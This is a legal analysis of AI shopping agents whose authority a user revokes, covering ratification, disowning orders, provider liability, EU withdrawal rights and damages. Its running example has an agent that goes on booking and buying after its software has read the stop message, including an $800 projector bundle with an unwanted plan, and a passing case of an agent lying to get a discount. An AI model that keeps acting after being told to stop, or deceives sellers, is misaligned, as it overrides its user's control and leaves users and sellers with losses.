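A hold is usually an offer that someone has promised to keep open, but businesses use the word loosely. An owner may set a room aside as a courtesy and remain free to let it to someone else, or may grant an option, which removes that freedom. A "hold" can also be a booking that the customer may cancel without charge before a deadline. Only that kind puts the customer at risk of having to pay. If the AI agent agreed, while it still had authority, to terms that turned the hold into a paid booking after 24 hours, the user could not object that silence is not acceptance, because the agent had already accepted those terms.

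The user owes nothing for the hold in the launch example and can let it lapse. The legal system again determines whether the owner must keep the room until then. Under section 87 of the Restatement of Contracts, a signed written offer can be a binding option if it proposes a fair exchange within a reasonable time and states that something, even something nominal, was given in return for keeping it open. A free hold probably contains no such statement, and section 2-205 does not apply because a room is not goods. An American owner could therefore probably release the room early by telling the user, but under the European rule on fixed times, the owner would have to keep it until the hold expires.

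In either case the hold belongs to the user, because the AI agent obtained it for them while acting with authority. A user who wants to run the event without the agent can still take the room. If the hold is a true option, neither a rejection nor a counter-offer ends the user's power to accept. Cozzillio's *The Option Contract* quotes section 37 of the Restatement of Contracts for this rule and describes it as the majority position. So even if the AI agent had tried at 10:08 to bargain the price down, the user could still take the room at the original price.

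### The lamps, and who pays for them

The user has been bound by a $2,000 contract since the lamp seller accepted at 10:01. In a similar example from UNIDROIT's comments, a sales representative accepts a university's order for computers. The contract directly binds the manufacturer and the university, and the representative has no duty to deliver anything. Likewise, the lamp contract obliges the user to pay and the seller to deliver the lamps. If the user now refuses them, the user repudiates the contract, and any right to withdraw would have to come from contract law.

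With the caterer's $5,000, this brings the total to $7,000. The room hold adds nothing.

When a contract is only partly performed, somebody must still pay, take delivery and answer the seller's questions, and the AI agent needs authority for each of these steps when it takes them. Suppose the seller asks after the revocation whether it may send steel lamps instead of brass. If the AI agent agrees, it changes the contract without actual authority, although a seller who knew nothing of the revocation might still be able to rely on the answer. UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting covers such steps, since Article 2 includes messages that modify or terminate a contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also define automated "actions" to include performance and giving notices, but none of their four draft terms deals with stopping a system partway through.

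India has a separate rule for payment. Indian Kanoon's *Section 204 in The Indian Contract Act, 1872* bars a principal from revoking authority that the agent has partly exercised, as far as it concerns such "acts and obligations as arise from acts already done in the agency". In the section's two illustrations, the principal tells an agent to buy 1,000 bales of cotton and pay for them with the principal's money, which the agent already holds.

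In the first illustration, the agent buys the cotton in the agent's own name and is therefore personally liable for the price, so the principal cannot revoke the authority to pay. In the second, the agent buys in the principal's name and is not personally liable, so the principal can revoke it.

The difference protects the agent. An agent who owes the seller for the principal's cotton would otherwise have to pay without being able to use the money set aside for it. An agent who doesn't owe the seller loses nothing when the principal takes back control of the money. But the second principal has still bought 1,000 bales and has to pay for them some other way. The English case *Read v Anderson* involves a similar concern for agents.

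An AI model cannot owe the price of cotton, so the first illustration can apply only if the provider is the legal agent. The table shows how the rule might then apply to the lamps if the user revoked authority before the seller received the money.

| How the AI agent buys the lamps | Who owes the seller | Can the user revoke the authority to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's name, with the user's card | User | Yes, but the user still owes the seller |
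| In the provider's name, with money the user has deposited | Provider | No, because the provider is liable for the price |
| In the user's name, with the provider's card | User | Unclear, because the provider owes the card issuer but not the seller |

The last arrangement fits neither illustration. The provider is not liable for the price, but it may owe the card issuer the same amount. Section 204's general wording is wide enough to cover that debt if the provider had already authorised the charge when the user revoked. If the provider had not authorised it, it could decline to pay, and the revocation would leave it no worse off.

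If the user has deposited no money, the provider needs a legal right to repayment instead. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency*, a guide by Tan Cheng Han, states that at common law agents can generally recover from the principal all liabilities they reasonably incurred in carrying out their authority. A provider that paid $2,000 for the lamps on the user's instructions could rely on this rule, unless its terms of service allocated the cost differently.

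It may be hard to tell in whose name the software bought something. According to Singapore Law Watch, words such as "on behalf of" show that an agent is not contracting personally, but a signature followed only by "agent" is ambiguous. If an order comes from a provider's business account and does not mention a user, it looks like the provider's own purchase.

The sources disagree about who is bound if the seller had no reason to suspect that a user existed. Under Article 2.2.4 of UNIDROIT's Principles, the contract generally binds only the agent and the seller. In UNIDROIT's illustration, an art dealer buys a painting for a client without mentioning the client, and the artist can claim only against the dealer. At common law, a seller who discovers the principal may hold either the agent or the principal liable, but not both. The user probably ends up paying the $2,000 under either rule, since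 a provider that pays the seller can ask the user to reimburse it. The difference would matter most if the provider became insolvent before paying.

### Acts to protect the user after revocation

An agent that has lost its authority may still have limited power to act. Article 2.2.10(2) of the UNIDROIT Principles allows it to carry out acts "necessary to prevent harm to the principal's interests". Article 3:209(3) of the *Principles of European Contract Law* grants similar authority, but only for a reasonable time. The 1983 Geneva convention on agency in international sales has almost the same rule, but the Max-EuP encyclopedia entry *Authority of Agents* notes that the convention had not entered into force. The Restatement's sections on how authority ends contain no equivalent.

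In UNIDROIT's illustration, an agent buys perishable goods and then learns that the principal has died. The agent may resell the goods or store them in a suitable warehouse. This is an easy case because the goods would spoil and the principal cannot give instructions. The user in the launch example had sent a message two minutes before the software read it and can still send another.

Releasing the room hold would therefore be hard to justify. The hold costs nothing and expires by itself, so keeping it does no harm, but releasing it might if the user meant to go on planning the event personally or with another agent. Releasing it would be easier to justify if the hold were about to become a paid booking and the agent could not reach the user in time.

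Withdrawing the offer to the caterer is more plausible, because the user would owe $5,000 as soon as the caterer accepted. But whether that debt would harm the user depends on what the user wants. A withdrawal at 10:12 would have protected the user if the message at 10:10 said that the event was off, but it could have lost them the caterer if the message said "I'll take it from here". Software would have to infer from a short message which of these the user meant, and if it was wrong, it would be taking the kind of step that the user had just told it to stop taking.

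Court decisions are of little help so far. UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, an index of decisions on UNIDROIT's Principles, lists only one case under Article 2.2.10, a 2016 decision of an appeal court in Asunción, Paraguay. The case is listed under what third parties know, so it does not appear to concern protective acts.

In the United States, if the user had called off the event, the AI agent might not need authority to tell the caterer. Its message could count as reliable information under section 43 of the Restatement of Contracts. In *Angel v. Tauch*, for example, the decisive email came from a rival creditor's lawyer. Under the European rule on fixed times, even an authorised withdrawal at 10:12 would have failed.

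Article 2.2.10(2) of UNIDROIT's rules on agents permits steps to protect the user after revocation but does not require them. The rules cover dealings with third parties and leave the duties between principal and agent to their contract and national law. The article therefore gives the user no claim against a provider whose software read the revocation and then did nothing about the caterer. The user had made the offer and was responsible for making sure that someone withdrew it.

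The user can avoid much of this uncertainty by ending the AI agent's authority in two steps. They could first write, "Make no new commitments, withdraw every offer that nobody has accepted, and report back", then revoke the agent's remaining authority once the report arrives. The agent would have actual authority to withdraw the offers, so nobody would need to ask whether the withdrawals were necessary. In the launch example, the agent would have read that instruction at 10:12, two minutes before the caterer accepted. If it had immediately written to the caterer to withdraw the offer, an American user would probably have saved $5,000.

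## Adopting or disowning steps taken after revocation

A purchase an AI agent makes after its actual authority has ended does not bind the user unless the seller can rely on another rule, such as apparent authority. The user may still want what the agent bought. Agency law lets a principal adopt an unauthorised act afterwards (ratification) or disown it by refusing to be bound.

Suppose the AI agent in the launch example makes one more purchase. At 10:16, four minutes after its software has read the revocation, a queued step buys a $600 projector. The order also includes a $200 service plan, which the seller's terms describe as non-refundable. The seller charges $800 to the user's card, emails an automatic receipt and ships the projector overnight. The user has never dealt with this seller, so the seller has little besides the card details to support a claim of apparent authority.

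A user can ratify a purchase made after revocation, or disown it for lack of authority, only if agency law applies, directly or by analogy. If a court instead treats the software as a tool and attributes the order to the user, the purchase was the user's own from the start.

### What counts as adopting an act

Section 4.01 of the Restatement of Agency defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", which gives the act the same effect as if an agent with actual authority had done it. The principal can affirm expressly or through conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), a Ninth Circuit decision about debt collectors, repeats one of the Restatement's illustrations. A car salesperson defames a competitor on television without permission to speak for the dealer. The dealer ratifies the statement by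 congratulating the salesperson on the appearance, without needing to contact anyone else. A user who answers "great, thanks" when the AI agent reports the venue booking has probably ratified the booking in the same way.

A principal can also ratify a purchase by paying for it. In an illustration from UNIDROIT's official comments, an agent buys goods above the permitted price, and the principal pays the seller's bill by bank transfer without objecting. This ratifies the purchase even though the principal tells neither the agent nor the seller about the payment. The $800 card charge is different because it went through at 10:16 without any decision by the user.

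To count as adoption, the principal's conduct must also point to the particular act. DeMott's *Ratification* describes *Siener v. Zeff*, a Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and kept the money. The client recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court found no clear ratification, because nothing the client had signed gave the payment that effect. A user who asks the provider to refund the projector can likewise say they were seeking compensation, not adopting the purchase.

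Under section 4.03, an act can be ratified only if the person who did it acted, or claimed to act, as an agent. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports a case in which a marketing company sent unlawful text messages advertising loans. The lenders could not ratify the messages because the company was not their agent and had not claimed to be. An AI agent that orders "on behalf of" a named user does claim to be an agent, but a court that requires the agent to be a person would have to treat the provider as the agent. If it did not, the user could not ratify the order, and a user who wanted the venue would need a new contract, which the venue might offer only at a higher price.

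If the order does not mention the user, whether the user can ratify it depends on the country. The third Restatement lets an undisclosed principal ratify, while English law does not. According to Singapore Law Watch, nobody can ratify an illegal act or one that never had any legal effect. In the United States, under section 4.04 of the Restatement, a principal who existed at the time of the act needs legal capacity only when ratifying, while English law requires it both at the time of the act and at ratification.

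### The backdating effect

Under section 4.02, ratification is retroactive. If the venue booking at 10:11 was unauthorised and the user ratifies it at 3 p.m., the contract dates from 10:11 and the price is $3,000, even if the venue has since raised its prices. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, since the principal can watch the market before deciding.

Ratification cannot take away rights that someone else has acquired in the meantime. If the venue lets the room to another client at noon, the user's ratification at three does not displace that client. According to Singapore Law Watch, the user might still sue the venue for breach, provided they ratified within a reasonable time. An American venue could argue that it had already withdrawn by letting the room to the other client.

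Ratification also cannot extend a fixed deadline. Singapore Law Watch gives the example of an option to buy property within 14 days. If an agent exercises it without authority, the principal must ratify before the 14 days end. Suppose the room hold in the launch example is a true option and the AI agent exercises it at 10:30, after the revocation. The user has until 10:03 the next morning, when the hold expires, to adopt that step.

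If the provider is the legal agent, adopting a purchase also affects the user's claims against it. Ratification normally releases the agent from claims for exceeding its authority and restores its right to commission. So a user who adopts the venue booking because the price is good may lose any claim over the software's failure to stop. The Restatement makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In its illustration, an agent lends the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal claims the money in the bankruptcy, but the agent remains liable. French and Belgian law go further and let a principal ratify while expressly reserving claims against the agent.

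### Facts in an unread log

Section 4.06 protects a principal who ratifies without knowing the material facts and without realising that they don't know them. This matters for AI agents because the user may not have read any of a log that contains every relevant fact. Suppose the receipt lists only a "projector bundle", and the service plan and the time of the order appear only in the agent's log. The user plugs in the projector, assuming that the agent bought it before the revocation.

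The seller could argue that the user knew whatever the software recorded. As DeMott and Tan explain, the law generally imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal in dealings with third parties. But an agent that exceeds its authority nearly always knows what it has done. If that knowledge counted as the principal's, the requirement in section 4.06 would protect almost nobody. A program also might not be the kind of agent whose knowledge the law imputes.

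*Henderson* suggests a better test. USA Funds owned defaulted student loans and hired a servicing company, which in turn hired debt collectors. USA Funds had access to regular reports on the collectors, and its audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found that they were calling borrowers on numbers the borrowers had not agreed to. It recommended corrections but did not object when the servicing company kept using the same collectors, and it kept accepting the money they collected. The court held that a jury could find ratification, either because USA Funds knew of the unlawful calls or because of its "willful ignorance", meaning that it knew enough to make a reasonable person investigate and went ahead anyway.

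One of the three judges in *Henderson* dissented on whether there was enough evidence of ratification, and the case concerned unlawful calls, not a purchase. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Ratification* is stricter and requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. Under either test, an unread log that the user has no reason to suspect should not be enough to show ratification. If the provider had sent an alert headed "1 order completed after your stop request", and the user ignored it and used the projector, the seller would have a good argument for ratification under *Henderson*.

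Keeping a benefit does not prove that the user knew of every obligation attached to it. *What Amounts To Ratification*, a section of an older contracts treatise, describes a company that paid an employee's wages without knowing that someone had also promised, without authority, to pay the employee's house rent. Paying the wages did not ratify the promise to pay the rent. Similarly, a user who keeps the projector without knowing about the service plan has not adopted the plan. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Ratification* (1984), an article of that state's civil code, accepting a benefit is tacit ratification only if the person knows of the obligation that comes with it.

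### Silence after an automatic receipt

DeMott writes that a principal who merely stays silent after learning of an unauthorised act has not consented to it. But if a seller has filled ten earlier orders from the AI agent and the user has always paid without comment, the seller may reasonably take another silence as approval, especially if the user keeps the goods. In South Africa, the seller must show that ratification is the only reasonable interpretation of the principal's conduct, while Belgian law treats a long silence as implied ratification.

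In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) advise providers to let customers review and correct a purchase before it becomes final. They argue that a customer who could correct an error but chooses not to has "arguably adopted the transaction as final". This is persuasive for a confirmation screen, which asks the customer to decide, but weaker for a receipt that arrives after the purchase, especially if the customer never opens it. A receipt offering free cancellation until the next morning would be somewhere in between.

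Even without ratification, a user's silence can have legal consequences if the seller acts on it. Under section 4.08 of the Restatement, a person who appears to have ratified a transaction may be unable to deny it once a third party has reasonably relied on that appearance to its detriment. Section 2.05 applies when a person knows that someone mistakenly believes a transaction is on that person's account and might act on the belief. A person who does not take reasonable steps to correct the mistake can be liable to a third party who justifiably relies on it. A user who opens the receipt at 10:20, sees that the projector ships at five and does nothing therefore takes a risk that a user who never opened the receipt does not.

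A user who reads the receipt, understands that the purchase came after the revocation and then uses the projector for a month has almost certainly ratified the purchase. Receiving the receipt is not enough by itself, and neither is taking an hour to answer it.

### The projector without the service plan

Section 4.07 requires a principal to ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it, so the user cannot keep the $600 projector and refuse the $200 plan if the agent bought them in a single transaction. Otherwise, as Singapore Law Watch explains, the third party would end up with a different contract from the one it agreed to. The seller may have priced the projector at $600 because it expected to make money on the plan.

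The answer therefore depends on whether the order was one transaction or two. If the seller offered the projector and plan together for $800, they are one transaction, and the user must adopt both or neither. If a separate company sold the plan under its own terms and the projector was available alone for $600, the user has a good case for treating them as two contracts and adopting only the one for the projector. A single click or card charge is some evidence of a single transaction, but one checkout can include several contracts.

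AI agents are likely to produce such bundles often. FBT Gibbons, an American law firm, gives the example of a user who authorises up to $500 for office supplies. The limit does not settle whether the agent may add a subscription or pay for faster delivery. A ranking or bundling feature may add such extras as part of the task, even if the user never considered them. The more an agent adds to each order, the more often the user will want only part of it.

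A user can still ask to keep part of a bundle. UNIDROIT's comments treat partial ratification as a proposal to change the contract, which the third party may refuse. The user could write: "I did not authorise this order. I will keep the projector for $600 without the plan, or return it." The seller may well agree rather than take the projector back. But starting to use the projector before the seller answers is risky, because a court could treat that as adopting the whole bundle. Dutch law is more favourable to the user, because a third party may have to accept partial ratification if that would reduce its loss.

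A user who ratifies the bundle also becomes responsible for how the agent obtained it. If the agent got a discount by falsely telling the seller that the user was a school, the user would have to answer for that statement.

The user can still choose between separate dealings. The venue and the projector are under different contracts with different sellers, so the user can adopt the first and disown the second. The programmes ordered at 10:20 are also a separate dealing, although it is less clear who ordered them and for whom.

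### How the seller can force a decision

The user can wait to see whether the purchase turns out well before ratifying it, so most legal systems give the third party some protection. Under section 4.05 of the Restatement, ratification is ineffective once circumstances would make it unfair to the third party. These circumstances include any sign that the third party has withdrawn. DeMott compares the rules of several countries.

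| Legal system | Must the user tell anyone that they have ratified? | What can the seller do before ratification? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Restatement) | No | Withdraw, apparently even if it knew that the agent lacked authority |
| England | No | Not withdraw, under *Bolton Partners v Lambert*, but the user must ratify within a reasonable time |
| Germany | Yes, the agent or the seller | Demand a decision, which counts as a refusal if none comes within two weeks; withdraw if it was unaware |
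| Netherlands | Yes, the seller | Set a reasonable deadline, but not withdraw just to get a better deal |
| UNIDROIT Principles | Only if the seller has set a deadline | Set a reasonable deadline; refuse to be bound if it was unaware |

Under Article 2.2.9 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a user who misses the seller's deadline can no longer ratify. An early version of the *Principles of European Contract Law* treated failure to answer in time as ratification, but a later text reversed that rule. The early rule would have been dangerous for users of AI agents, because the seller's question might go to an inbox that only the software had been reading.

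A seller's right under the UNIDROIT Principles to refuse ratification has little effect after a revocation. If the seller had no reason to know of the revocation, the purchase already binds both sides under Article 2.2.10, so the seller does not need the user to ratify it. A seller who knew of the revocation cannot use the right. The right matters mainly when the purchase was never within the agent's authority, for example because the user had told the agent from the start not to buy equipment.

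The same article makes disowning much harder. Under UNIDROIT's Principles, the user would owe $800 for the projector if the seller knew it was dealing with an agent but had no reason to know of the revocation. In the United States, the seller would have to establish apparent authority to collect.

### Disowning the purchase

A user who wants to disown the projector order should tell the seller promptly and return the projector unused. Telling only the AI agent or its provider is not enough, because the seller would still believe that the user was its customer. The message to the seller should state that the order came after the user had withdrawn the agent's authority and that the user does not adopt it. Asking only to "cancel my order" is riskier, because it could imply that the order was the user's.

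The clearest written version of these steps comes from a rule for a different problem. The Massachusetts General Court's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, section 10 of the state's version of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, lets an individual escape the effect of an error they made when dealing with another person's electronic agent, if the agent provided no chance to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other side and take reasonable steps to return or destroy what they received, as the other side instructs. They also must not have used what they received or gained any value from it.

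The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes this right as covering shopping agents' transactions, "even if the user made the error". Stern and Greenwood also apply it to mistakes by the customer's own agent. The text is narrower, covering only errors by the individual, whereas the projector purchase resulted from a fault in software acting for the user. It also protects only individuals, so a firm arranging a launch event could not use it. The three steps are still a sensible model, because each removes evidence that the seller could use to show ratification.

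The "non-refundable" label should not prevent the user from recovering the $200, because it is a term of a contract that, if the user is right, never bound them. If the user ratifies the bundle, they also accept the non-refundable term.

Getting the money back may be easier than settling the legal question. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), American consumer credit card rules treat a payment as authorised if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions. But consumers can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, and in practice the merchant rather than the bank then bears the loss. FBT Gibbons notes that the merchant's usual evidence of a genuine login, a confirmed payment and a delivered product does not rebut a customer's claim that the agent went too far.

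### Who bears the seller's loss

If the user disowns the purchase, an innocent seller may lose money. With a human agent, the seller could seek compensation from the agent. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who claims to contract for another person implicitly warrants that they have the power to do so, and is generally liable if they do not, even if they acted honestly. UNIDROIT's Article 2.2.6 has a similar rule, with an exception if the third party knew or should have known that the agent lacked authority.

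The agent owes the third party the benefit of the deal, not just the third party's expenses. Suppose the seller takes back the projector, resells it as opened stock for $500 and loses the $150 profit it would have made on the plan. Its total loss is $250. If the user ratifies, the agent owes nothing on this ground, because the seller gets the contract it expected.

A program cannot pay the $250. It also cannot give the warranty, because AI systems have no legal personality in English law, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. If nobody takes the program's place, the seller loses a claim it would have had against a human buyer.

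The provider is the obvious substitute. If it is the legal agent, as *Agents Aren't Agents* maintains, section 6.10 could apply to it directly. Even if it is not, there is an economic argument for making it bear the loss. *Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen, 2001) applies the least-cost avoider principle to mistaken contracts made by agents, placing the loss on whoever could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. For the projector, that is surely the provider, whose software had already read the revocation and needed only to check for it before paying. The seller could not have discovered the revocation, and the user had already done what was needed to stop the agent.

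The provider also has the best records. FBT Gibbons suggests that if a system cannot show how an instruction led to a purchase, the party best placed to reconstruct the events may bear the loss. This would give providers a reason to keep usable logs and discourage them from using vague ones to blame the user.

The strongest legal objection is that the provider may not have promised the seller anything. If the order names only the user, the seller may not know which company runs the software, so finding an implied warranty by that company is artificial.

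Provider liability could also be expensive for reasons that have little to do with fault. Some users will send unclear revocations, and others will regret a purchase and claim they had already told the agent to stop. The provider would have to investigate each claim or pay it, and would pass the cost on to all its customers. Stern and Greenwood found that many AI model suppliers put much of the liability on the businesses that build agents with their models, sometimes without a cap. A small provider could therefore have to pay for a failure in another company's model.

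Retailers can partly protect themselves by adding terms on authority, ratification and liability for purchases by AI agents, as Pinsent Masons advises. Such terms could require the buyer to report an unauthorised order within a day. But if the agent had no authority to place the order, it probably had none to accept those terms for the user either. The retailer would need the user's own agreement, perhaps obtained when the user opened an account.

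Desai (2026) argues for using computer science to solve the problems that agency law identifies, instead of applying rules for human agents to software. Desai contends that the structure of modern software already addresses several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. This is a good reason to require or encourage a check for revocation before each payment. But the check does not compensate a seller when it fails, and if it is cheap, there is a stronger argument for making a provider that omitted it pay for the loss.

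The case for holding the provider liable is therefore strongest for purchases made after the software has read the revocation. It is weaker for the venue booking at 10:11, when the message had reached the provider but the software had had only about a minute to act on it. If the user runs the software on their own computer, there is no provider to hold liable. The seller would then bear the loss unless it could show that the user's own conduct or carelessness had led it to rely on the order.

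## Leaving a contract that already binds the user

The lamp seller accepted at 10:01 and the caterer at 10:14, and both contracts bind the user despite the revocation. A user who has called off the event may be able to cancel under the contract or a statute. If neither allows it, the user can refuse to perform, but this is repudiation, a breach of contract for which the user owes the other side compensation.

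### Cancellation rights in the contract

Many sellers let customers cancel for free until a deadline, or for a fee. If the lamp seller's terms allow free cancellation until dispatch, the user has that right because the AI agent accepted those terms, even if the user has never read them. The user must also follow any cancellation procedure in the terms. A message that arrives after dispatch is too late to cancel under those terms, and the seller may treat it as a repudiation.

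The caterer's case is different because the AI agent wrote the offer. The user can cancel under the contract only if the offer included a right to cancel. A provider could have its software add this right to every offer, for example free cancellation within 24 hours of acceptance. Some suppliers would refuse the term, but the user could use it to cancel contracts with those that accepted.

The user should send the cancellation personally, because the agent no longer has authority to do so. "Please cancel my order" is the right wording here, but it is risky for a user who wants to disown an unauthorised purchase.

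### The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal

In the European Union, a consumer can withdraw from most distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the conclusion of the contract for services. The Consumer Rights Directive grants this right, and EUR-Lex publishes the amended text as *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022).

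A consumer is a natural person acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A firm or self-employed person who arranges a launch event for their business therefore has no right to withdraw. A distance contract is one that a trader and a consumer conclude entirely by remote communication, under a scheme the trader has organised for selling remotely. An AI agent's purchase from an online shop easily fits this definition, but it might not cover an order from a caterer who normally deals in person and happened to answer one email.

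The exclusions from the right of withdrawal cover many of the services booked for an event. Article 16(l) of *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) excludes non-residential accommodation, goods transport, car rental, catering and leisure services if the contract sets a date or period for performance. The usual justification is that the trader reserves capacity and may be unable to fill it after a late withdrawal. Article 3(3)(k) exempts passenger transport from nearly all of the directive. The table applies these rules to bookings for a private party.

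| What the AI agent bought | Can the consumer withdraw? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps from an online shop | Yes | Ordinary goods |
| Catering for a set date | No | Article 16(l) |
| A hotel room for set nights | No | Article 16(l) |
| A party room for a set evening | Probably not | Likely to count as accommodation or a leisure service |
| A train or air ticket | No | Article 3(3)(k) |
| Planning by an online decorator | Yes | Not an excluded service, but the consumer may owe something for work already done |

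The decorator's entry shows how an AI agent can reduce the value of the right to withdraw. A consumer who asks for a service to begin during the 14 days and then withdraws must pay the trader reasonable costs. An AI agent built to finish tasks quickly could easily make that request by ticking "start immediately".

Before the contract binds the consumer, the trader must explain the right of withdrawal or state that none exists. An AI agent might receive this information without passing it on. The consumer may have to pay to return goods, but not if the trader failed to mention that cost (Article 6(6)).

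### Who placed the order

The right of withdrawal applies whether or not a human placed the order. The directive defines a consumer by the purpose of the purchase and a distance contract by how the parties communicated. Nothing in it requires consumers to act in person, and Article 3(5) leaves general questions of contract formation to national law. A seller would therefore have a weak argument in pointing out that the definition of a trader expressly includes acting through someone else, while the definition of a consumer does not.

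The European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) attributes a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who deployed it. The resulting contract is therefore between a consumer and a trader, and the trader's duties under consumer law stay the same.

The right to withdraw depends on whose name the AI agent buys in. If the provider buys the lamps in its own name, the buyer is a company and has no right to withdraw. The user would then have to rely on their contract with the provider.

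By withdrawing, a consumer can also avoid arguing over whether the AI agent had authority. Suppose the agent buys the $800 projector bundle for a private party, and the user cannot prove that they had already revoked its authority. The user could write, "I did not authorise this order. If it binds me, I withdraw from it." In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, head of the company Nametag, warns that banks treat purchases by an authorised AI agent as the customer's responsibility. A consumer who withdraws in time can claim the refund from the seller without having to persuade the bank that the purchase was unauthorised.

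The consumer's contract with the AI provider is a separate distance contract, and the consumer may be able to withdraw from it too. Doing so would not cancel the lamp order.

### The online withdrawal function

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has required traders to let consumers withdraw from contracts online. Article 11a, which EU Monitor reproduces from the 2023 amending directive, applies to distance contracts made through an online interface. According to Mondaq, the consumer selects "withdraw from contract here" or similar words, then confirms. The Council of the EU (2023) says that leaving a distance contract should not be more burdensome than entering it.

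EU directives generally take effect through national legislation, so the start of the withdrawal button requirement was less certain in some member states than in others. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reported shortly before the deadline that Belgium had not yet passed the necessary law. In July, K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) described the requirement as in effect in all member states through local legislation.

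The function supplements the older ways of withdrawing, so a consumer can still send an email, which is useful if the AI agent bought through an account that the consumer cannot open. A trader may not have to provide the function when the AI agent orders through a direct connection between two computer systems, because that connection may not count as an online interface. The consumer would have the right to withdraw either way.

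The new function does not help a user who discovers in the third month that an AI agent took out a subscription. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) recommend that the planned Digital Fairness Act include an easy way to cancel subscriptions. In February, they expected the European Commission to propose it in the last quarter of 2026. Apple, TikTok and Temu were among the companies that supported or contributed to the project, although all three writers take sole responsibility for its views.

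### Air bookings in the United States

The United States has no general right to withdraw from online purchases, but it has a narrow rule for air tickets. Under 14 CFR 259.5(b)(4) (eCFR, *§ 259.5 Customer Service Plan*), airlines must let customers either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without paying or cancel it without penalty for at least 24 hours after making it, if they book a week or more before departure. The rule is not limited to consumers, so firms can use it too.

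Suppose the AI agent buys a speaker a $400 ticket at 10:06 a.m. for a flight ten days later. If the airline offers cancellation, the user has until 10:06 the next morning to cancel and get the $400 back. The 24 hours start when the agent makes the reservation, even if the user learns of it later. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*, the airline must then refund a credit card payment within seven business days.

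The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers only free holds and the AI agent pays at once, the federal rule gives the user no right to a refund. A cautious AI agent would therefore check the airline's policy before paying.

The rule was in force in July 2026, when airlines and regulators were both reducing passenger protection. The text of section 259.5 as of 9 July, a week after its latest amendment, contains the rule. CBS News' *American Airlines makes its flight refund policy more restrictive* (2026) reported on 30 July that American had cut its policy to the federal minimum. The airline had previously given refunds within 24 hours of purchase for flights as little as two days away. Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* (2026) describes plans for further changes to the refund rules, but those concern which cancellations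 by an airline entitle passengers to a refund.

This right may depend on whether an AI agent made the booking. The Department of Transportation's guidance excludes tickets that customers book through online travel agencies, travel agents or "other third-party agents". It describes a travel agency as finding and booking travel on the customer's behalf, which is also a fair description of what an AI agent does.

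Whether the user has booked directly with the airline probably depends on who sells the ticket. If the software fills in the form on the airline's own website with the user's details, the user has booked directly, much as if they had used a browser. If the provider sells the ticket through its own booking service, it resembles an online travel agency, and the user depends on the provider's refund policy. An airline could still argue that any software that chooses a flight for a customer is a third-party agent.

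### Repudiation of the lamp contract

If the user has no right to cancel the order for the lamps, they can still refuse them and pay damages. Section 2-610 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers repudiation before performance is due. According to the official comments in the Code of the District of Columbia, repudiation requires an open statement that the party will not perform, or conduct that makes performance impossible or shows a clear determination not to continue.

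The refusal must also substantially impair the value of the contract to the other side. Refusing all the lamps plainly does this, but refusing one out of twenty might not, because the test in the comments is whether making the seller wait and accept performance without that part would cause material inconvenience or injustice.

Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-610*, the seller may either wait a commercially reasonable time for the user to perform or pursue its remedies at once, even after telling the user it would wait. In either case, it can suspend its own performance. The remedies in the Code of the District of Columbia's *§ 28:2–703. Seller’s remedies in general* include withholding the goods, reselling them and claiming damages. The seller can sometimes claim the full price, for example if the lamps carry the user's logo and nobody else will buy them.

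The Code of the District of Columbia's *§ 28:2–708. Seller's damages for non-acceptance or repudiation* sets the ordinary measure of damages as the unpaid contract price less the market price, plus incidental costs, less any expenses the seller saved because of the breach. If the lamps have a market price of $1,700, the basic damages are $2,000 − $1,700 = $300. If the seller also spends $60 storing and relisting the lamps but saves $40 on delivery, the user owes $300 + $60 − $40 = $320.

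The basic measure uses the market price when and where the seller was due to offer the lamps (the "time and place for tender"), according to the official comment from the Hawaii State Legislature. It does not use the price at 10:10, when the user revoked the AI agent's authority. If the lamps are due on Friday and the market price has risen to $2,000 by then, the basic measure is zero.

### When the seller can claim lost profit

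The ordinary measure can undercompensate a seller with plenty of stock. Suppose the lamp seller can obtain as many lamps as customers want, and it sells the user's set to someone else. If that customer would have bought a set anyway, the seller has made one sale instead of two.

Section 2-708(2) therefore allows the seller to claim its lost profit, including reasonable overhead, when the ordinary measure of damages would leave it worse off than performance would have. If obtaining and delivering the lamps would have cost $1,300, the lost profit is $700. With the $60 of incidental costs, the user owes $760.

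| Seller's position | Calculation | User owes |
|---|---|---|
| One set to sell, market price $1,700 | $300 + $60 − $40 | $320 |
| One set to sell, market price $2,000 | $0 + $60 − $40 | $20 |
| Ample stock and a lost sale | $700 + $60 | $760 |

In an example from Sophia, an online course provider, a buyer refuses an original painting and a set of prints. The seller can sell the painting only once, so a resale replaces the lost sale. The prints are more like the lamps, because someone who buys a print later might have bought one anyway.

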